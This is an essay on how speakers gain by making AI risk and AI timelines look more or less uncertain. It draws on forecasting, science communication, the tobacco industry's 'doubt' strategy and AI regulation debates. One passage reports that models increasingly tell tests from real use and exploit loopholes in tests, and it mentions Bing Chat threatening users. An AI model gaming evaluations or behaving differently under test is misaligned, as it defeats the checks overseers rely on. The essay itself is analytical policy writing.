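# Who benefits from making AI risk and timelines look uncertain

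## What does it mean to make AI risk look more or less uncertain than it is?

Researchers, company executives and forecasters disagree about when artificial intelligence (AI) will outdo people at most kinds of work, and about whether such capable systems could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. The answers matter to governments deciding whether to regulate AI companies, investors deciding whether to fund them, and people choosing a career. Most of these audiences hear the forecasts second-hand, from AI companies, campaign groups, research institutes and newspapers. Many of these sources stand to gain or lose depending on how dangerous AI looks and how divided the experts look. Because "uncertain" can mean several different things, a few definitions are needed before examining who gains and whether that distorts how they present the forecasts.

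### Timelines and risk estimates

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level matters because people use the same terms, especially "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), for different levels. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates when there will be AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, meaning he thinks it is equally likely to arrive before or after then. He gives an 80% chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away.

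A forecast given as a single date leaves out most of the forecaster's uncertainty. Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of short timelines, of when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will happen by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Ord's own distribution supports both the concern that AI could transform the world in a few years and the more conservative reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely.

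A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a stated catastrophe within a stated period. People in the field often call it "p(doom)" without specifying either. The 2024 forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several meanings of the term, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die soon after superintelligence arrives, if it arrives. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away and probably lethal could give 1% for the first and 80% for the last.

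Even a carefully worded probability leaves out how much the expert knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, splits a judgement into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which together add up to one. He calculates the probability by dividing the certainty for by the total certainty for and against, which leaves out ignorance. An estimate of 25% could therefore come from an expert at 0.25, 0.75 and 0, who thinks she knows everything relevant and finds catastrophe fairly unlikely, or from one at 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, who has almost no evidence either way. A minister who hears "25%" cannot tell which. Lohn would have the minister also ask how strong the evidence is on each side, though he concedes that experts may be no better at putting numbers on that.

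### Uncertainty and disagreement

Personal uncertainty is how unsure one person is, measured by how widely they spread their probability across possible outcomes. Expert disagreement is how far apart different experts' estimates are. Economists have long kept the two separate. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) compared forecasters' single best guesses about inflation and output growth with the probabilities they assigned to a range of outcomes. The differences between the best guesses tended to understate how unsure the forecasters were.

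The spread in a pooled forecast comes partly from each forecaster's own uncertainty and partly from disagreement between forecasters. If spread is measured by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, the total is exactly the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. Suppose two forecasters expect AGI in 2038 and 2042, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Individual uncertainty contributes 100 and disagreement contributes 4, for a total of 104. Now suppose two others expect it in 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. Individual uncertainty contributes 4 and disagreement contributes 100, so the total is the same, and both pooled forecasts centre on 2040. Yet the first two forecasters agree that nobody knows the date, while the second two are both confident and at least one is badly wrong. A government that hears only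 "experts are uncertain" cannot know whether to plan for many dates or to ask the two confident forecasters what evidence would settle their disagreement.

Disagreement among forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty can also change separately. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) separates the two in a survey of inflation forecasters and finds that, when inflation is below its target, the forecasters disagree more while each stays as confident as before. The opposite can happen in theory. In the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), some forecasters have older information than others. If that gap stays fixed while everyone's information ages, their forecasts converge on the same long-run average even as each forecaster becomes less certain. Experts may therefore agree only because they lack recent information.

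Apparent disagreement, or how divided experts look to an outsider, depends on what the person describing them chooses to report. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) found that AI experts fall into two camps, and that 78% of them think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A headline writer could honestly report either a split or a consensus from these findings.

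### Two panels of ten experts

Suppose ten experts are asked for the probability of the same catastrophe over the same period, and they answer in one of two ways.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | all ten say 10% | nine say 1%, one says 91% |
| Mean | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 1% |
| Lowest and highest | 10% and 10% | 1% and 91% |

Panel A gives a speaker little choice of what to report, but panel B can be accurately summarized in at least three ways. A speaker who wants to alarm people can report that the experts' average estimate is 10%. One who wants to calm them can report that the typical expert puts the risk at 1%, and one who wants to show a field in disarray can report that estimates range from 1% to 91%. A broadcaster who invites one guest from each side makes the experts look evenly split when they are divided nine to one.

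The best summary depends on its use. A listener who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should act on the mean, even though nobody on panel B believes in 10%. A listener who wants to know what most experts think should take the median. Lohn describes a technique called logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same evidence and reached different conclusions. In a case like this, it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. On panel B it gives about 2%, because the lone high estimate has less influence than it does on the mean. Anyone with the full list of ten answers can see all of this at once, which is a good reason to ask for it.

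### Exaggerating the danger and exaggerating the dispute

A speaker can exaggerate the danger by making the probability of catastrophe look higher than the evidence or the experts' estimates support, or exaggerate the dispute by making the experts look further apart than they are. Exaggerating the dispute is possible without misstating the probability. For example, someone who called panel A bitterly divided would be wrong about the dispute but could still be right that the average is 10%. A speaker can also understate the danger or the dispute, which makes four distortions in all.

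| Distortion | How it might look with the panels | Someone who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Danger too high | Quoting the 91% as the view of panel B | A campaign group that raises money on urgency |
| Danger too low | Quoting the 1% and leaving out the dissenter | An AI company that wants to release a product without outside tests |
| Dispute too wide | Presenting panel B as an even split | A minister who would rather put off a decision |
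| Dispute too narrow | Presenting panel B's mean as the shared view of all ten | A sponsor of a bill who wants to call the science settled |

These pairings are plausible but not fixed. A company can gain from a frightening account of its product if it also advertises the product's power, and an opponent of the bill can also narrow the dispute by claiming that no serious expert is worried. The example of the minister comes from Ord, who expects many ministers to respond to a wide range of possible dates by believing whichever date they like, or by waiting. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't.

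Experiments on audiences suggest why someone might play up disagreement among experts rather than stress how little anyone knows. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 experiments. Most of the harm to credibility and belief came from "consensus uncertainty", in which the audience sees scientists in conflict, and that kind of message never had a positive effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles and found an effect of −0.12 standard deviations for showing disagreement, against +0.09 on credibility for admitting gaps in knowledge. Both effects are small, but experts seem to lose little by admitting they are unsure, while showing them in conflict does some damage. Deliberately making a question look less settled than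 the evidence leaves it is called manufactured doubt, and the best-known case is the tobacco industry.

### Benefit, motivated belief and deceit

Listing someone in the right-hand column of that table is a mild charge. It means the person would gain if others held a certain belief, and one can establish this from salaries, shareholdings, donations or votes without knowing what the person thinks. A roofer who reports a leak gains if the owner believes him, whether or not the roof leaks.

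Motivated belief, which means holding a view because it benefits you, is a more serious charge. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, thinks that vested interests, mainly financial ones, shape the AI debate through motivated reasoning and groupthink. This is plausible in general but hard to show for any particular person. It would take evidence that someone's belief changed with their interests while the facts available to them stayed the same, ideally from before and after they changed jobs or sold shares. A correlation between employer and opinion is not enough, because people's existing fears about AI influence whether they apply to work on its safety or to build it. Pay and belief would therefore be correlated even if pay had never changed anyone's mind. People also learn new things in a new job. Someone who joins an AI company may change her estimate because she sees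 models that outsiders have not seen.

Deceit means spreading a claim while knowing it to be false, so proving it requires evidence of what the speaker believed at the time. An internal memo, a private message or a colleague's testimony that contradicts the public statement would count. A change of public position would not, because people change their minds. Deceit is even harder to prove when the claim involves probabilities. An executive who privately puts the risk at 5% and publicly says that AI "could" end humanity has said nothing false. The same is true of a speaker who quotes only the median of panel B. To accuse that speaker of misleading people on purpose, one would need to show that he had seen all ten answers and chose the median for the impression it would leave.

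### Cheap talk and costly statements

A listener who cannot read a speaker's private messages can still ask what the speaker gave up by making a statement. Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it, true or false, does not directly change what the speaker gets. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally for either a demanding or an undemanding job and does not know her ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can take her word. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and Rayco learns nothing from her claim. An AI company that assures a regulator its model is safe is often in this second position, as is a campaign group that tells donors the danger is urgent, because each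 wants to be believed whether or not its claim is true.

Most cases lie between. Suppose ability runs evenly from 0 to 10 and Sally wants Rayco to overrate her by one point. Precise claims fail, because she adds a point, Rayco subtracts it, and she adds another. But suppose Rayco recognizes only two messages, "low", which it takes to mean below 3 and so about 1.5 on average, and "high", which it takes to mean above 3 and so about 6.5. If Sally's ability is 2, she would like Rayco to think it is 3. Since 1.5 is closer to 3 than 6.5 is, she truthfully says "low". Farrell and Rabin credit the general result to Crawford and Sobel. The more a speaker wants to exaggerate, the vaguer a believable message has to be, until the incentive is so strong that no message conveys any information. So "a serious risk" from a speaker with a stake in the matter may carry some information even when the precision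 of "14%" from the same speaker can't be trusted.

A statement is costly if making it loses the speaker money, position or allies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) groups these costs by when the speaker bears them. A forecaster who publishes a dated prediction under her own name ties her hands, because she loses reputation if it fails. An employee who resigns and gives up shares bears a sunk cost at the outset. A company that accepts years of outside inspection bears the cost in instalments, and one that spends heavily on making its models easier to interpret may earn some of the money back later.

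A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere speaker would refuse to make it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Even an aggressive government would have to expect to lose more than it gained by breaking that promise. Otherwise it would make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage. The same test applies to companies and campaigners. A $10 million gift to safety research is weak evidence of a firm's sincerity if the firm expects a reputation for responsibility to bring in $1 billion.

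A sacrifice that passes the test is evidence of sincerity, but not of accuracy. The employee who resigned over a danger believes in it but may be mistaken. The evidence also weakens over time. Patell and Guest point out that governments change their personnel and officials change their aims, so a signal that was honest when sent can mislead later. Similarly, a warning that a company's founders made at great sacrifice is poor evidence of what its managers believe ten years later.

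## How is doubt used to delay regulation, and is it used on AI?

A company may be able to delay regulation just by persuading legislators that nobody knows yet whether its product is safe, because legislators tend to wait when they think a question is open. American tobacco companies did this for more than forty years, and several researchers have asked whether AI companies are doing it too, or could.

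### How the tobacco companies answered the health findings

The evidence against cigarettes was strong by 1953. The historian Allan Brandt described the main studies when he testified for the US government in its lawsuit against Philip Morris. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported on 684 lung-cancer patients, very few of whom were non-smokers. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill studied almost 650 patients and a control group, and concluded that smoking was a cause of the disease. Wynder then painted cigarette tar on mice, and many developed tumours.

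On 15 December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide how to respond to evidence linking smoking to cancer. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they brought in the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which nine days later wrote a memo calling the link "a serious problem of public relations". Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton* reports that the firm's president, John Hill, thought denying the facts would look self-interested and demanding more science would work better. The companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it in an advertisement in 448 newspapers. Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces the opening, in which the companies granted that "doctors of professional standing" had done the experiments on mice and objected only that the field did not regard the results as conclusive.

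A request for more research is hard to argue with because scientists always have more to learn. A company that pays for the research also looks responsible while everyone waits for the results.

Meanwhile, the companies' own scientists were reporting evidence that linked smoking to cancer. Brandt quotes a February 1953 review in which Claude Teague, a researcher at RJ Reynolds, concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman isolated cancer-causing hydrocarbons from the smoke of the firm's Camel cigarettes and wrote that the company needed a way to remove them.

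Brandt dates the scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer to the mid-1950s. In 1957 a study group organized by four American health bodies counted sixteen studies in five countries, all linking smoking to lung cancer, and called the causal link established "beyond reasonable doubt". The group asked for further research to clarify the details, while judging the evidence already good enough to consider public health measures.

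The companies kept asking for proof. *Conspiring to Fight Science* quotes a 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson that contains the line "Doubt is our product". The research committee, under a new name, lasted until a legal settlement dissolved it in 1998, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris used a strategy it called "sand in the gears" to delay a US Environmental Protection Agency risk assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

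The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway named this method the "tobacco strategy" in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) and traced it through later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. Some doubters were motivated by money, but some of the most effective were eminent scientists from other fields who had political reasons to take part.

The name may overstate the tobacco industry's role, though. Sugar producers had set up a research foundation in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954. The European Environment Agency points out that sponsoring and publishing research is expensive, so companies are likely to do more of it than public health groups.

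### Baum on scepticism about superintelligence

Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, asked whether the same thing could happen with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the question better, from politicized scepticism, which people voice in public to achieve something else, though one statement can be both. Tobacco companies used politicized scepticism to protect the profits they made from a risky product, and they directed it at officials and the public, rarely at scientists.

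Baum also describes a politicized scepticism that has no commercial motive. In the early decades of AI, researchers made grand predictions, missed them and lost funding. After the critical Lighthill report of 1973, for example, the British Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI research. Researchers who remember such a slump have a reason to play down talk of superintelligence.

The distinction depends on the speaker's purpose, so it is about as hard to apply as the charge of deceit. Baum found only hints of politicized scepticism in 2018. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most of the argument was civil and took place in academic journals. Of 45 projects aiming at AGI, only two dismissed concerns about the risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had voiced scepticism, and one observer suspected Zuckerberg of protecting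 his business, but Baum says this may be only conjecture. He adds that a parent company may not share its researchers' views. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it.

Baum expected the tobacco strategy to work unusually well if anyone tried it on superintelligence. The people who would build the technology are also some of the experts best placed to judge it, but the agronomists who grew tobacco were not the ones who studied cancer. Many AI researchers were already sincerely sceptical, so a company could quote them instead of hiring sceptics. The uncertainty would probably also last, because nobody can run a safety test on a machine that does not exist, whereas climate scientists can demonstrate the basic physics of warming in a laboratory. Some of the companies involved, such as Facebook and Google, also own the platforms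 on which people would read about the dispute.

Baum proposed several responses:

- Sceptics who argue in good faith should learn how others might use their words, and turn down events where they would serve as a political tool.
- Researchers should work harder towards a consensus and publicize it.
- People outside the companies should approach them early, before they settle on a policy of promoting doubt.
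- Anyone correcting a false claim should lead with the correct information, warn readers before repeating the false claim, and explain what is true in its place.

He also wanted the AI community to insist that nobody exploit the burden of proof for private gain, because it could be too late to act by the time the uncertainty is gone.

The proposal about consensus could lead researchers to announce agreement before the evidence warrants it, which would make the dispute look narrower than it is. Baum took no side on whether the sceptics were right, and he acknowledged that politicized scepticism might do good if it blocked a harmful regulation. He also foresaw that companies might prefer to voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible.

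### Misleading people with genuine studies

Internal documents can show what tobacco companies intended, but it is harder to show that doubt delayed regulation. Smoking was ingrained among doctors and legislators, and the industry gave money to politicians, so change might have been slow anyway. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to isolate the effect of selective evidence.

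In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55%, but they do not know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment and tries it if that confidence is above one half. In every round the scientists run a fixed number of trials, see their neighbours' results, and update their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Officials start out sceptical, run no trials, and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist who prefers the old treatment sees every result and, without inventing any, passes on to the officials only those in which the new treatment did badly.

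Suppose each study consists of ten trials. If the true success rate is 55%, about 26% of studies will show fewer than five successes by chance. Twenty honest scientists will therefore give the propagandist about five such studies per round.

Suppose an official thinks the new treatment's success rate is either 55% or 45%, and starts with 25% confidence, or odds of 1 to 3, that it is 55%. Each success multiplies her odds by 11/9 and each failure multiplies them by 9/11. If the twenty studies together contain 110 successes and 90 failures, the full record multiplies her odds by (11/9)²⁰, or about 55. If the five unfavourable studies had 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 successes, their total of 18 successes and 32 failures multiplies her odds by about 0.06.

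| What the official sees | Her confidence in the new treatment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| All twenty studies, once each | 95% |
| Only the propagandist's five | 2% |
| Ten typical studies, plus the propagandist's five | 13% |
| All twenty, plus the propagandist's five again | 53% |

The official's arithmetic is correct, but she treats selected studies as typical and, in the last row, counts five of them twice. Weatherall and colleagues allowed double counting in their main model on the grounds that repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed double counting, the propagandist was less effective, but the pattern was much the same.

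In many of the simulations, the scientists become almost certain of the truth while the officials become almost certain of the falsehood. Officials do better if they consult more scientists or if the new treatment's advantage is larger. Study size also matters a great deal, because small studies are more likely to mislead by chance. At a 55% success rate, about 13% of hundred-trial studies would show fewer than fifty successes, but fewer than one in a thousand of thousand-trial studies would show fewer than five hundred. Adding scientists to the field often makes officials' beliefs less accurate if each official still listens to the same number, because the propagandist gets more studies to choose from. A long scientific debate can help him for the same reason.

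The propagandist can also run his own studies and publish only the ones he likes. This works best when the studies are tiny. If he has the resources for a thousand trials, he could run each one as a separate study and publish only the 450 or so failures. But sharing other people's work is cheaper and safer, and often more effective. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research on asbestos and lung cancer was sound and reached a true conclusion. His work helped the industry by drawing attention to a different cause of the disease.

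In the model, selective sharing can sway even people who reason well from the evidence they see. The model doesn't measure how much of the delay in regulating tobacco came from selective sharing. It also assumes that officials never suspect the evidence has been filtered, while real officials might suspect this and discount what they hear.

The model fits questions about AI better when researchers can test them repeatedly, such as whether a chatbot helps novices plan a biological attack. If the studies are small, a company could truthfully cite only the reassuring ones, and a campaign group could do the same with the alarming ones. If the true success rate were 45%, about 26% of ten-trial studies would show success in more than half their trials, and citing only those would exaggerate the risk. Researchers can't run repeated trials of human extinction, so on that question a propagandist would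 have to select among arguments and expert opinions.

### When waiting for evidence is worth it

Doubt delays regulation only if people accept uncertainty about a danger as a reason to wait. Sometimes it is one, but that also depends on how large the harm would be and how much the rule would cost. Suppose a rule costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million harm that has a 5% chance of happening. The expected net benefit of acting now is 0.05 × $100 million − $1 million = $4 million.

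Now suppose the government waits for research that will settle the question perfectly. If the danger is not real, the government saves the cost of the rule. If it is real, the government brings in the rule and gains 99, unless the harm has become unavoidable in the meantime, which has probability *q*. Waiting is then worth 0.05 × 99 × (1 − *q*), or 4.95(1 − *q*), which is more than 4 only if *q* is below about 19%. This threshold depends heavily on the cost of the rule.

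| Cost of the rule | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.995(1 − *q*) | about 2% |
| 1 | 4 | 4.95(1 − *q*) | about 19% |
| 4 | 1 | 4.8(1 − *q*) | about 79% |

These calculations overstate the benefit of waiting by assuming that the research is free and gives a perfect answer, and the benefit of acting by assuming that the rule works completely. Still, they show that uncertainty about the danger is not enough to justify delay. An argument for delay also needs estimates of what the rule would cost and how likely the answer is to come too late.

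A company might also sincerely prefer to wait when the public should not. If a firm pays the whole cost of 1 but would suffer only a tenth of the harm, acting now is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 to it, so it does better by waiting whatever *q* is. A campaign group that pays nothing for the rule has the opposite bias and will want to act now even when waiting is better for everyone else.

### Calls for more evidence on AI

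AI abilities change quickly and evidence about their effects takes time to collect, so governments face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on the report, which makes no specific policy recommendations.

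Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For dangers that depend on future abilities, the evidence comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This weakens the case for waiting to regulate, because the tests that governments are waiting for may miss dangerous abilities.

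Many people have asked for stronger evidence before governments regulate AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples, two of them about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In 2024, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. Newsom vetoed the bill and wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Later that year, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued against new kinds of regulation until people understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

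Academics have made similar arguments. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimating the probability of an AGI catastrophe is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. The same year, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. A note added in October 2024 said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

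The article should have disclosed those ties so that readers could allow for them. The omission does not make its argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues identified no such tie for twelve of its authors. Casper and colleagues have a small stake too, since they recommend compulsory outside risk assessments and Casper has published on what access outside auditors need. None of the statements they quote comes from an AI company's own submission to a legislature. The examples show that politicians, investors and academics use the argument, but not how hard AI companies press it.

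Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess which industry each concerns, to show how much the argument resembles older ones. One comes from 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the Lofgren letter. The resemblance is striking, but it is weak evidence about motive, because an honest scientist who had little evidence would also say so.

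A stronger argument against waiting for evidence is that AI companies hold much of it and can choose what to release. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also warn companies against recording dangers in writing, because a court may later see the record. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. A government that waits for evidence may therefore wait a long time even if the danger is real.

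Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because many of those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such rules, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one.

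The table of costs gives Casper and colleagues limited support, since a rule that costs 0.1 is worth adopting now unless the chance of being too late is under about 2%. But they may be too confident that process rules impose little burden. They answer the objection about burden by saying that leading developers have already promised to do much of the work, which is little evidence of the burden on a smaller company.

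### How far the tobacco comparison holds

The case against the tobacco companies rests on the gap between what they said in public and what their own scientists had written, and it grew stronger with time. In December 1953 a cautious person could still have asked for more research. Even Teague wrote of suspicion and probable causes in his review, although the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* had already called the association strong enough to count as proof in the everyday sense. The companies were still asking for more research at the end of the decade, after the studies had come in.

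No comparable finding exists on the risk of extinction from AI. Doctors could count lung-cancer deaths among smokers and non-smokers, and by 1957 every study they compared had linked smoking to the disease. Estimates of extinction risk rest on forecasts and arguments about systems that nobody has built, and Field found that experts fall into camps. An executive who says the danger is unproven is describing the evidence correctly. Calling him a merchant of doubt would require documents showing that he believed otherwise. Such documents from the tobacco industry came out decades later, largely through lawsuits.

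Another difference is that several heads of AI companies have publicly warned that their own products could be catastrophic, while tobacco executives gave no such warning about cigarettes. In 2025, when AI companies could not rule out that new models might help novices develop biological weapons, several released those models with extra safeguards, according to Bengio and colleagues. RJ Reynolds received a warning from its own laboratory in 1956 but kept telling the public that nobody had proved any harm.

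Demanding proof is in one respect more dangerous with AI than it was with tobacco. Cigarettes killed people one at a time, so evidence built up while most smokers could still quit. An AI catastrophe, if it happened, might happen only once, and the proof would come too late to prevent it. This means *q* in the earlier sum could be large. That is disputed, and someone who expects dangerous systems to cause smaller accidents first will estimate it lower.

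The comparison fits better on narrower questions, where a company can test its own product and keep the results private. A company would be using the tobacco strategy if its researchers found that a model's safeguards failed and its lobbyists then told legislators that nobody knew whether the safeguards worked. None of the examples Casper and colleagues collect shows this. Microsoft's silence about Bing Chat kept useful evidence from outsiders, but it was not a denial of something the company knew.

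### The case for asking for evidence

The earlier calculation favoured acting now because it assumed a 5% chance of harm. If the chance is 0.5%, acting now is worth 0.005 × 100 − 1 = −0.5, and waiting is better even if the answer is certain to come late. So Narayanan and Kapoor have a serious point when they object that nobody has data from which to derive the 5%. A government that acted on every such number would have to regulate against any harm anyone could imagine. But their objection also applies to inaction. A government that declines to regulate is betting that the chance is low or that there is time to wait, and it has no past data for that bet either.

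Casado's question about marginal risk is also fair. If a search engine already gives a would-be attacker the same instructions, a rule that applies only to chatbots will prevent little harm. His firm invests in technology companies that such a rule might affect, which is a reason to check his answer carefully but doesn't make the question less fair. Early rules can also target the wrong thing. Some proposals apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Casper and colleagues concede that computing power can be a poor guide to danger.

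The two academic camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors applied their high standard of evidence only to highly committal policies, and they also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and his colleagues want the law to require many of the same measures. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were all in the writing group for the 2026 report that describes the evidence dilemma.

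People still disagree about who must collect the evidence and whether companies may refuse. A company can consistently oppose a ban for lack of evidence while supporting compulsory incident reporting. But if it also opposes reporting for lack of evidence, it is asking for evidence while making it harder for anyone else to get. It may have other reasons to oppose reporting, such as trade secrets or compliance costs, and legislators can ask it to defend those reasons openly.

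## What do AI companies gain from warning, reassuring or staying vague?

Unlike tobacco companies, which said nobody had proved that cigarettes were harmful, the heads of several AI companies say that their products might kill everyone and that they need more money to build them. Some critics think these warnings advertise the products, others that they draw attention away from the harm the products already do, and others that they help the companies win rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. A company can also gain by reassuring people or staying vague, and it may do all three in the same month for different audiences.

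### Danger as advertising

AI companies need investors to believe that they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and warning that it could cause extinction makes it sound powerful. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization can surely handle your work email. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio argues that a warning can be both true and good for sales, and he counts Coxon's as part of the pitch, "intentional or not".

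This claim needs evidence that the warnings bring in customers or money. Serazio offers little, and his own research suggests that warnings don't help with ordinary customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes promote AI as help with a book club or a child's fan letter, so the companies that paid for them don't seem to think that fear sells chatbots.

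The argument works better for investors, who are betting on what AI may do later. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the promise that AGI is close keeps money flowing into chips and data centres. In its view, talk of existential risk often has the same effect, because it also makes the systems look all-powerful. Part of this argument is out of date. The institute wrote in 2025 that the mythology of AGI hid how shallow the existing models were. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 unreleased models from Anthropic had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. A company with models like that has less need to talk about catastrophe to convince investors that its models are powerful.

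Hiring provides more direct evidence of a gain, because Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is one of the people giving the warnings, describes it himself. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He presents this as proof that good conduct spreads, but it also means that a reputation for worrying about AI helps Anthropic hire people its rivals want.

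### Distraction from present harms

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies talk about future dangers to avoid regulation of present ones, and that this tactic replaces the tobacco industry's requests for more research. Kayser-Bril heads the journalism team at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making. His main example begins in March 2023, when Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. Politicians were then negotiating the European Union's AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. None of the executives stopped work. By September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the warning that AI could cause extinction and praising voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United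 States. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's account, but it also fits others. France, Germany and Italy argued that autumn for letting developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves, partly to protect European start-ups. The final Act also gave developers of the most capable models duties that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft, which would be an odd result for a campaign to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives held a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. He quotes no internal document or former employee to show this.

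The distraction works only if attention to extinction displaces attention to something else. American politics in 2026 does not fit this well. Executives' warnings dominated the autumn, yet Senator Chris Murphy was still urging Democrats to campaign on data centres and the protection of workers and children, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Displacement is more plausible where time is short, as in a committee that can pass only one AI bill a year. The AI Now Institute makes the related argument that debate about extinction has reduced policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down, at the expense of a broader discussion of AI's effects on society.

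Both groups work on the harms AI does now, so they would gain if attention moved back there, though that doesn't make them wrong.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

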